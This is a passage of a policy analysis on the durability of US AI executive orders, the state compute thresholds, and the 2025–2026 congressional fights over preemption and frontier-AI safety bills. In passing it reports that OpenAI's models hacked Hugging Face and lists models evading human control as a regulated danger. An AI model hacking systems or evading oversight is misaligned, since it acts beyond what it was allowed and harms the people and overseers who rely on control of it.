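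Revoking Biden's order ended little regular reporting by developers, although Bloomberg Government's *Biden’s Sweeping AI Order Scrapped by Trump in Regulatory Reset* (2025) reported that it immediately halted safety and transparency requirements for them. The Bureau of Industry and Security had run one survey, but it took 317 days to propose the quarterly reporting rule and had only 131 days left to finish it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Trump’s Week One Actions on AI, What’s Affected, and What Comes Next* explained that Trump froze all unfinished regulations when he took office, which stopped the rule without any need to argue about the Defense Production Act. In February 2026, a tracker of federal rules still showed no final version.

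The freeze also covered a proposed rule that would have made American cloud companies report foreign customers who used their computers to train large models. That rule had a different legal basis, a national emergency over foreign cyberattacks, according to the White House's *House Document 118-75*. Obama had declared the emergency in 2015, and Trump had extended the response to cloud services on his last full day in office in 2021. Biden was therefore building on Trump's own policy, but this did not save the rule, since a new president can drop a predecessor's policy even when its legal basis is strong enough to hold up in court.

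A finished rule would have been harder to remove, though perhaps not much harder to make ineffective. In January 2025, a week before Biden left office, the same bureau published a binding export rule on AI chips and model weights, which reused the threshold of 10^26 operations. On 13 May, two days before companies had to start complying with the main requirements, the new administration told officials not to enforce the rule, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. Formally cancelling it takes another rule, which the bureau had still not issued in March 2026, according to BTW Media's *US withdraws proposed rule on AI chip export controls*. The export rule therefore formally remained in place more than a year after Biden's AI order was revoked, but companies did not have to obey its main requirements.

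### What survived

| Part of the order or related work | Fate | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to collect reports on models and clusters | Revoked | 20 January 2025 | CustomsMobile |
| Quarterly reporting rule | Lapsed before completion | Frozen in January 2025 | Americans for Responsible Innovation |
| Cloud companies' reports on foreign customers | Lapsed before completion | Frozen in January 2025 | Americans for Responsible Innovation |
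| Memos on the government's own use of AI | Sent back for revision | 23 January 2025 | CustomsMobile |
| NIST's guide to generative AI risks | Already public at the revocation | Before January 2025 | Americans for Responsible Innovation |
| AI Safety Institute | Renamed CAISI and kept | June 2025 | AI Governance Handbook's *US Federal* |
| Threshold of 10^26 operations | Copied into state statutes | September 2025 to July 2026 | CSIS |
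| Threshold of 10^23 for biological models | Absent from the three state laws | Lost with the order in January 2025 | CustomsMobile |

The AI Safety Institute did not depend on the order. The Commerce Department announced it at about the same time and gave it some of the order's work, but set it up under existing powers. Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Amazon were among more than 45 organisations that had asked Congress to give the institute a basis in law. In January 2025 Americans for Responsible Innovation predicted that Trump would keep the institute in some form but change its name and stress innovation, as happened that June. An office can therefore outlast the president who created it if the next one finds it useful, though the new president decides what it is for.

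The compute threshold lasted for a different reason. It was a simple number that legislators could copy, and CSIS traces the thresholds in the state bills to Biden's order. SB 1047 had already used the figure by the time Trump revoked the order. California, New York and Illinois then wrote it into law.

None of the three state laws copied the order's lower threshold for biological models, despite Newsom's concern about small, specialised models. A biology model trained with 10^24 operations would have been at ten times Biden's threshold, but it is at only a hundredth of California's.

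The order's list of dangers has lasted better. SB 53 also covers weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and models that evade human control. Legislators may not have copied the list, though, since researchers and companies were worried about the same dangers.

### How long executive orders usually last

Most executive orders survive, at least on paper. Lowande and Poznansky (2024), in *Executive action that lasts*, examined nearly 6,500 orders from 1937 to January 2021 and found that presidents had never formally revoked 74 percent of them. On average, an order had an 11 percent chance of being revoked in the next full presidential term. That chance was about 4.5 percentage points higher if the next president came from the other party, and about 3 points higher if the president who signed the order had a friendly Congress.

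Thrower (2017), in *To Revoke or Not Revoke*, offered an explanation for the second effect. A president who faces an opposing Congress tends to issue more moderate orders, which give a successor less reason to object. Thrower's study of revocations from 1937 to 2013 also considered how the political climate changes after an order is signed.

*Between Two Fires*, a manuscript that builds on that work, focuses more on the president who revokes an order. It covers 2,951 non-ceremonial orders from 1955 to 2013. Presidents revoked 33 percent of them and substantially amended 11 percent. The odds of revocation in a given year were 86 percent lower when the sitting president faced an opposing Congress than when the president's party controlled Congress. They were 83 percent lower when 46 percent of the public disapproved of the president than when 28 percent did. Presidents were most likely to revoke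 the orders furthest from their own views.

| Factor | Effect on the chance of revocation | Biden's AI order |
|---|---|---|
| Signed under a divided government | Lower | Yes, Republicans held the House |
| Based on a statute passed in the previous year | Lower | No, the Defense Production Act dates from 1950 |
| Next president from the other party | Higher | Yes |
| Next president has a friendly Congress | Higher | Yes |
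| Next president strongly disagrees with the policy | Higher | Yes, Trump's party had promised repeal |

For a contested order, the other party's stated plans are better evidence of whether it will last than the history of thousands of orders that few people remember. The Republicans had named Biden's order and promised to repeal it. A forecast based only on the averages would probably have put the chance that the next president would revoke it below 20 percent, which was too low given that promise. None of these studies measures the effect of a campaign promise.

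The averages also make orders look more durable than they are. An order on a forgotten subject can stay in force for decades because nobody gains by revoking it. In 1986, a single order revoked hundreds of old ones. Presidents may also be revoking orders faster than they used to. George W. Bush revoked 25 of Clinton's orders in his first year, Obama revoked nine of Bush's in 2009, and Trump revoked eleven of Obama's in 2017. In 2025, Trump cancelled 78 items in one day. These included memoranda as well as orders, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the increase is large.

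Lowande and Poznansky's most useful finding for AI policy is that presidents are less likely to revoke orders that release, move or assign government property or staff, whose effects are hard to reverse. Presidents revoked 21 percent of these orders, compared with 30 percent of the rest. In 2015, for example, Obama recalled some kinds of military equipment from local police, including tracked armoured vehicles. Trump revoked that order in 2017, but in Michigan the army had already taken the vehicles away for target practice.

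Biden's AI order was mostly easy to reverse. It asked agencies for reports, guidelines and proposals, and a new president could stop most of the unfinished work. The guidelines that NIST had already published were harder to reverse, because the government could withdraw its support for them but people who had read them would still know what they said.

### What would outlast Trump's orders

A president who takes office in January 2029 could likewise revoke all of Trump's AI orders that day. Presidents have revoked orders most freely under the conditions that a Democrat with a Democratic Congress would have.

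The December 2025 order against state AI laws has produced little that would remain if a new president revoked it. That president could also close the Justice Department's task force and drop the threat to withhold grants. The order directs the Federal Communications Commission only to start a proceeding on "whether to adopt" a national reporting standard (White House, 2025). If the commission adopted one, repealing it would require another proceeding. A state that had agreed not to enforce its AI law in return for a grant might have to keep that agreement until the grant ended.

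Court rulings would last longest. If the task force persuaded the Supreme Court that making a company publish its assessments of catastrophic risk violates the First Amendment, no president could reverse that ruling by revoking the order, and Congress would face the same limit if it tried to impose a similar duty by federal law. A ruling based on the dormant Commerce Clause would be less permanent, because Congress can authorise state laws that would otherwise burden commerce too much. An administration that wants a federal disclosure law therefore has reason to prefer the Commerce Clause argument.

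The June 2026 order on AI security is no more durable than Biden's 2023 order. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that it relies on existing funds. In its 2027 budget, the Treasury did not specifically request money for the new clearinghouse on software flaws. Participation is voluntary, so companies could also stop offering the government early access while the order was still in force. Its lasting effects would be practical, such as repaired software, better-protected military networks and officials who have learned how to test models.

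Companies that prefer light regulation cannot rely on the order either. Defense One (2026) reported that the order forbids agencies to require licences or approval before release, but section 3(c) does not go that far. Even a complete ban on such requirements would protect companies only until a president revoked it.

Policies can also return after a revocation. The Congressional Research Service found that some tasks in the June order resemble tasks in Biden's 2023 order. For instance, Biden told the Defense and Homeland Security departments to try using AI to find and fix flaws in government software, and three years later Trump ordered agencies to expand their use of AI for cyber defence. Biden's last AI order, signed on 14 January 2025, aimed to speed up data centre construction on federal land. Trump left it in place for six months, then replaced it with his own order, which also offers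 federal land to data centre builders. Both parties wanted these policies, so revoking the orders changed less than it appeared to.

Compulsory oversight of frontier models does not yet have that kind of support from both parties' presidents. A future president could bring back Biden's reporting system under section 705, as long as Congress keeps renewing the Defense Production Act. A bureau that proposed its rule in the first year would have time to finish it and collect several rounds of reports, which would be useful even if the next president ended the system. But the reporting requirement could then come and go like the rule on union notices, and a company that trains models over several years would not know what it had to report.

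Other measures need Congress from the start. An executive order cannot spend more than Congress has appropriated, so a president could not use one to give CAISI $100 million a year. An order also could not protect the head of an AI regulator from dismissal by a later president, or displace state laws without authority from Congress. A general power to block unsafe models needs a statute. Trump's export directive against Anthropic showed that a president can sometimes improvise such a power, but only on doubtful legal grounds.

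## Whether Congress will act, and whether its law would hold

Congress tried twice in 2025 to stop states from regulating AI, and in 2026 members of both parties drafted federal safety rules. By early December 2026, none of these proposals had become law. Democrats won both houses in the 3 November elections, which makes a law on frontier models in 2027 more likely, but President Trump can veto it. He could also sign a law and then decline to enforce it.

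### Two failed moratoriums

The Senate needs 60 of its 100 votes to end debate on most bills. Republicans held 53 seats in 2025, so they put the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a budget bill, which can pass with a simple majority. Because Senate rules limit such bills to taxes and spending, Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, rewrote the moratorium as a condition on federal broadband money.

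The House had passed its version 215 to 214 on 22 May. In the Senate, leaders could lose only three Republican votes, and Josh Hawley of Missouri was already working with Democrats to remove the clause. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee agreed with Cruz on a five-year version of the clause but backed out within a day, according to Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* On 1 July, senators voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause.

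That margin exaggerates the opposition, because Cruz voted to remove the moratorium once he had lost. The Senate passed the budget bill later that day by 51 to 50, with Vice President Vance breaking the tie. Republican leaders could not risk losing a single vote over AI, so a small group of Republicans was enough to defeat the moratorium.

Republicans tried again that autumn through the defence bill. Congress passes one every year, so members often attach measures that would struggle to pass on their own. Trump had said little in public about the first attempt, but on 18 November 2025 he called for "one Federal Standard instead of a patchwork," according to Duball's *Renewed push to preempt US state AI laws gains steam*.

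The defence bill needed 60 votes in the Senate, so it needed Democratic support. Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, said Congress had to let states lead because it had not produced suitable legislation itself. Two Republican governors, Ron DeSantis of Florida and Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, also objected. Republicans had not agreed on federal safety rules to offer Democrats in exchange. In early December party leaders left preemption out of the final text without a vote on it, and Trump signed his order against state AI laws on 11 December.

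### Why the 2026 bills stalled

Unlike the earlier attempts, the June 2026 draft by Obernolte and Trahan offered three years of preemption in return for federal safety duties. Both parties' leaders did not endorse it. A House Democratic commission on AI, led by Ted Lieu, Valerie Foushee and Josh Gottheimer, said the draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment," according to Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026). The AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, and the American Civil Liberties Union opposed its preemption clause.

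House Majority Leader Steve Scalise, a Republican, supported preemption but said he would look to the Energy and Commerce Committee and its chairman, Brett Guthrie, for an AI bill. Obernolte therefore lacked the backing of the people who decide what the House votes on. NetChoice, a technology industry group, liked much of the draft but objected to its "aggressive auditing regime," Roll Call reported.

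The sponsors narrowed the preemption clause before they introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, which seems to have eased the split among Democrats. On 16 September Lieu and Foushee joined Trahan and Obernolte in a letter urging House leaders to act on AI. The ten signatories, seven of them Democrats, wrote that House committees had already approved dozens of bipartisan AI bills, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

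The moment looked favourable for legislation. OpenAI's models had hacked Hugging Face, and in early September several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI had publicly warned that their own products might threaten humanity. Solender (2026) pointed out in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that recent bipartisan laws have mostly followed crises. After the pandemic and the attack on the Capitol in January 2021, Congress passed large bills on infrastructure and semiconductors and the first major gun safety law in decades.

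House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Louisiana Republican, signalled that the House would not act on AI before leaving for a six-week recess, and said Congress should "not smother American innovation." A crisis can win over undecided members, but the Speaker controls whether they get to vote. Some House Democrats asked Johnson to delay the recess until lawmakers had passed safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. Trump posted on 14 September that the idea of AI taking over the world was a "HOAX."

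The Senate came closer to a deal. Majority Leader John Thune, Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, discussed a bill that would let the government block unsafe models and would also override state AI laws. It would have given each party something it wanted, but the senators disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to verify and test their models, according to Stan.

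On 11 September, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) still called this bill the most likely route to action that year. By 29 September the talks had stalled. Cruz said "we don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill" and that his committee could not take it up until after the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). He had already cancelled a committee session on AI before the August recess, saying he wanted to concentrate on child safety.

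Other senators tried on their own. Hawley and Richard Blumenthal asked for a vote on their testing bill, John Kennedy of Louisiana prepared a kill switch bill, and Bernie Sanders of Vermont wanted to ban superintelligence. None had a date for a vote, according to *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Senate can also pass a bill quickly if no member objects. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill* (Belmore, 2026) reported that a Republican objection blocked Mark Warner's AI safety bill around 1 October, although two of his bills on other subjects passed.

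The outgoing Congress meets until January but has little time. It had to fund the government by 11 December and pass a defence bill, according to WilmerHale's *Lame Duck, High Stakes* (2026). These weeks are the Republicans' last chance to pass preemption while they control both houses, but they still need Democratic votes in the Senate.

The two House proposals of 19 November (Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI Act outline) are plans for the next Congress. Bills that have not passed lapse when it begins on 3 January, so sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Both proposals would let states keep stronger protections. Trahan had accepted preemption in June, when she needed Republican leaders to allow a vote, but after the election she no longer needed them.

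### What the elections changed

*The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, reported that Democrats had won 256 House seats to the Republicans' 169, and 55 Senate seats to 44, with a few races undecided. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* in the newsletter Transformer, thought Democrats might end up with 261 House seats and 56 Senate seats. The table below assumes that every member votes and that no Democrat breaks with the party.

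| Step | Votes needed | Democrats | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass a bill in the House | 218 | 256–261 | None |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 55–56 | 4–5 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 256–261 | 29–34 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 55–56 | 11–12 |

Democrats can therefore pass any bill they agree on in the House, and need only a few Republican votes in the Senate, but they are far short of the votes to override a veto. They could give CAISI more money through the budget route that Republicans tried in 2025, which avoids the 60-vote rule. That route would be of little use for safety frameworks or emergency orders, which are not mainly about spending, and Trump could veto a budget bill too.

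The new majorities don't need Trump's signature to subpoena documents, call executives to testify or refuse to confirm his nominees. WilmerHale expects them to ask how CAISI's mission has changed since it was the AI Safety Institute, and how leadership and staff changes have affected its independence. Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts joked about the large number of subpoenas Democrats would issue, according to Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026).

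It is less clear that voters gave Democrats a mandate on frontier models. *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) cites an exit poll in which more than half of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. But the question combined AI with data centres, and someone worried about electricity bills may have no opinion about audits of AI developers. Voters in at least 38 places approved bans or restrictions on data centres, but Hashim judged that AI did not decide people's votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

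The results may matter more for what members of Congress fear. Leading the Future, a campaign group funded by the AI industry, lost in South Carolina, which Hashim describes as the only competitive race it entered. Groups that favour safety rules won most of theirs. One race is weak evidence, and a campaign group can improve its record by backing candidates who were going to win anyway. Even so, members who feared losing their seats for supporting regulation now have less reason to fear it.

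### The dispute over a select committee

Senate Democrats also have to decide who will write the bill. On 19 November John Hickenlooper of Colorado wrote to the two candidates for majority leader, Chuck Schumer of New York and Chris Van Hollen of Maryland. He asked for a "day-one plan" and suggested a Select Committee on AI that would work alongside the existing committees (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). He also wanted senators to consider banning recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop more capable AI systems without human control.

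Van Hollen answered with a plan for a joint House-Senate committee. He would also give existing committees a stronger oversight role and advance bipartisan bills, including one that would require independent evaluation of leading AI companies, according to *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (Giella, 2026). In September, Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico had called for a bipartisan select committee, and Lieu had privately proposed one for the House.

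The argument for a new committee is that AI falls under too many existing ones. Commerce handles consumer protection, Judiciary handles liability, and others handle defence and intelligence. A single committee could hire technical staff and follow the subject full time. But a new committee takes time to set up, and the chairs of existing committees rarely give up the right to approve bills in their area. In 2007 House Democrats created a select committee on global warming, chaired by Markey, but it had no power to write legislation. The main climate bill came from Energy and Commerce two years later.

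Schumer already tried a special process in 2023, when he held much of the Senate's work on AI behind closed doors. Hickok and Rotenberg consider that a serious mistake, and the process produced no frontier law. A select committee would be useful for investigations, but Democrats who want a law early in 2027 would do better to send the bill through the Commerce Committee at once.

### The case that a law will pass in 2027

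Hashim's forecast, made on 4 November, is the boldest. He expects Congress to pass a bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act in the first few months of 2027. The bill would require testing and approval of the most powerful models.

The Senate arithmetic supports him. Thune, Cruz, Hawley and Kennedy have each negotiated or sponsored a bill on dangerous AI models. If all four supported the same text, they and a united Democratic caucus of 56 would provide the 60 votes needed. Several large developers also want a federal law, and more hacks like those of summer 2026 would put pressure on the rest.

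Trump is the main uncertainty, but he has changed course before. He signed the Accord with six AI companies within about two weeks of his "hoax" post. In May 2025 he signed the Take It Down Act, which requires websites to remove intimate images posted without consent, including AI fakes. Hashim thinks that the defeat could lead Trump to replace advisers and that companies will soften their opposition, which would make it easier for him to sign a bill.

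Democrats could also attach the law to the annual defence bill at the end of 2027. In December 2020, Trump vetoed that year's bill, partly because it did not repeal a law that protects internet companies from lawsuits. Congress overrode him by 322 to 87 in the House and 81 to 13 in the Senate. The bill included the National AI Initiative Act, which coordinates federal AI research, so Congress has already passed one AI law over Trump's veto. But the members who voted to override wanted to save the defence bill, and few were thinking about AI.

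### The case that it will not

The history of privacy law is the best reason to doubt that Congress will act. The Federal Trade Commission asked Congress for an online privacy law in 2000. In July 2022 the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved one 53 to 2, but the full House never voted on it. Speaker Nancy Pelosi worried that it would weaken California's privacy law, and Maria Cantwell, who then chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, thought its enforcement provisions were too weak. House leaders stopped another attempt in 2024. Meanwhile, about 20 states have passed general privacy laws.

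Preemption could divide supporters of an AI law in the same way. Trump and many Republicans want one national rule, and they could refuse to sign or vote for a bill without one. If Democrats agreed to override California's law, they could lose some of their own members' votes, and each Democratic vote lost in the Senate would have to be replaced by another Republican one. *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny* (Bracy, 2026) reports that Frank Pallone of New Jersey is in line to chair the Energy and Commerce Committee. He helped write the 2022 privacy bill and knows the problem well, but privacy may also compete with AI for his committee's time.

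Bills have failed before despite large majorities in Congress. In 2009 Democrats held the presidency and, for part of that Congress, 60 seats in the Senate. The House passed a climate bill by 219 to 212, but the Senate never voted on it. A bipartisan vote in one house is not enough either. In July 2024 the Senate passed a bill on children's online safety by 91 to 3, and the House did not take it up. Casey Newton, a technology journalist, fears that Congress will handle AI as it handled social media, which it discussed for years after 2016 without passing meaningful rules.

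Democrats are also divided on substance. Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar of Texas want to curb superintelligence and pause new data centres. Rep. Scott Peters of California, who helped release the June draft, called the discussion "pretty populist, pretty devoid of fact." Some Democrats may prefer to keep AI as an issue for the 2028 presidential election. Trahan argued in December, in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (2026), that the party cannot wait until then to deliver.

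The comparison with privacy has limits. A frontier AI law would bind a handful of companies, some of which are asking for one, whereas a general privacy law would bind most large businesses in the country, many of which lobbied against strict rules. Also, no single event created pressure for a privacy law the way the hacks of 2026 did for an AI law.

The House will probably pass a frontier bill in 2027, and the Senate has a reasonable chance of doing so. Hashim's timetable looks too fast. The semiconductor law of 2022 had broad support from both parties and still took 14 months from its first Senate vote to the president's signature. Nothing Trump has said suggests that he would sign a bill requiring government approval of models. A narrower law is more likely, attached to a bill he needs and providing for incident reports, a secure basis for CAISI and some form of emergency order. If Thune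 and Cruz publicly backed a text with Democrats by spring, that would be good evidence for the faster forecast. A Republican demand for broad preemption would make it less likely that any law passes.

### What would make the law last

A frontier AI law would be difficult to pass because it would normally need 60 votes in the Senate, but the same requirement would make it much harder to repeal than an executive order. An administration could still ignore the law without repealing it.

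A law that survives in court may still go unenforced, as the TikTok ban did. In April 2024 Congress required the app's Chinese owner to sell it or face a ban in the United States, and the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law in January 2025. Trump took office three days later and told the Justice Department not to enforce it, an instruction he kept extending for the rest of the year. Only the US Attorney General could enforce the ban. The Obernolte and Trahan texts would let state attorneys general sue as well, which would make it harder for a president to block enforcement of a frontier law.

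An agency can also lose its money, staff or leaders while its statute stays the same. Congress stopped funding its own Office of Technology Assessment in 1995 but never repealed the law that created it. Two financial regulators that came under attack in 2025 are a closer comparison: the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit listed companies, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which polices lenders.

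| | Accounting Oversight Board | CFPB |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | 2002, after Enron's collapse | 2010, after the financial crisis |
| Money | Fees on listed companies and brokers | The Federal Reserve, up to a legal cap |
| Leadership | Five members chosen by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | One director whom the Senate confirms |
| Attack in 2025 | The House voted to abolish it in the budget bill | The acting director halted most work and tried to dismiss about 1,500 of 1,700 staff |
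| Outcome that year | The Senate dropped the clause, and inspections continued | Courts held up the dismissals, and Congress cut the cap by nearly half |

Neither body depended on yearly votes in Congress for its money, so secure funding alone does not explain why one did better. The CFPB has to request its money from the Federal Reserve, and an acting director who wanted the agency to shrink could ask for less. Senate confirmation did not help either, because Trump dismissed the confirmed director and temporarily gave the job to his budget chief, Russell Vought.

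The Accounting Oversight Board was one step further from the White House, because the SEC appoints its members. This protected it only partly, since the SEC's chairman asked the board's head to resign that July. The board also survived because of the Senate rule on budget bills, which had earlier forced Cruz to rewrite the moratorium. The two cases suggest that control over an agency's leadership matters at least as much as its source of money, though they cannot prove a general rule.

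Trahan's proposed Office of AI Security would face the same risk. A Democratic Senate could refuse to confirm a hostile nominee, but Trump might then leave the office under an acting head of his choice. A board with fixed, staggered terms would be harder to capture all at once. But the Supreme Court has increasingly allowed presidents to dismiss members of such boards, so Congress should not rely on fixed terms alone.

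An AI office could lose its staff more easily than the CFPB could. An office of 100 people might depend on 20 or 30 who can test a frontier model, and AI companies would hire them quickly. Two years later, a court could order the government to take them back, but most would already have other jobs.

A law with a sunset clause, which ends it on a set date, can lapse even if a majority in Congress supports it. The clause means that supporters need 60 Senate votes to keep the law, whereas opponents would otherwise need 60 to repeal it. The June draft would have ended CAISI's authority three years after enactment. Had Congress passed it in March 2027, the centre would have needed renewal by March 2030, about a year into the next presidency. A 2015 law that lets companies share information about cyberattacks expired in September 2025 although both parties broadly supported it. Roll Call reported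 in June 2026 that political objections to a federal cybersecurity agency were still holding up a long-term renewal.

There is a reasonable argument for a sunset clause, because AI changes fast and the clause would force Congress to revisit the law. Congress could get much of that benefit by requiring a formal review every three years while leaving the safety duties in force. An end date would suit preemption better, since states could then act if the federal rules had become outdated.

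A frontier AI law may be most likely to fail through missed deadlines. Under the FRONTIER Act, a slow Under Secretary could indefinitely delay the largest developers' duty to hire a verifier, without consequences for the government.

Congress solved a similar problem in 1984 by providing that a ban on burying hazardous waste would take effect automatically if the Environmental Protection Agency missed a deadline for setting treatment standards. Companies that needed to dispose of waste then had a strong interest in the agency finishing its work, and it largely kept to the schedule. A frontier AI law could set default standards for safety frameworks that would apply if the Under Secretary issued none within a year. It could also let developers use state-licensed verifiers until the federal government had licensed its own.
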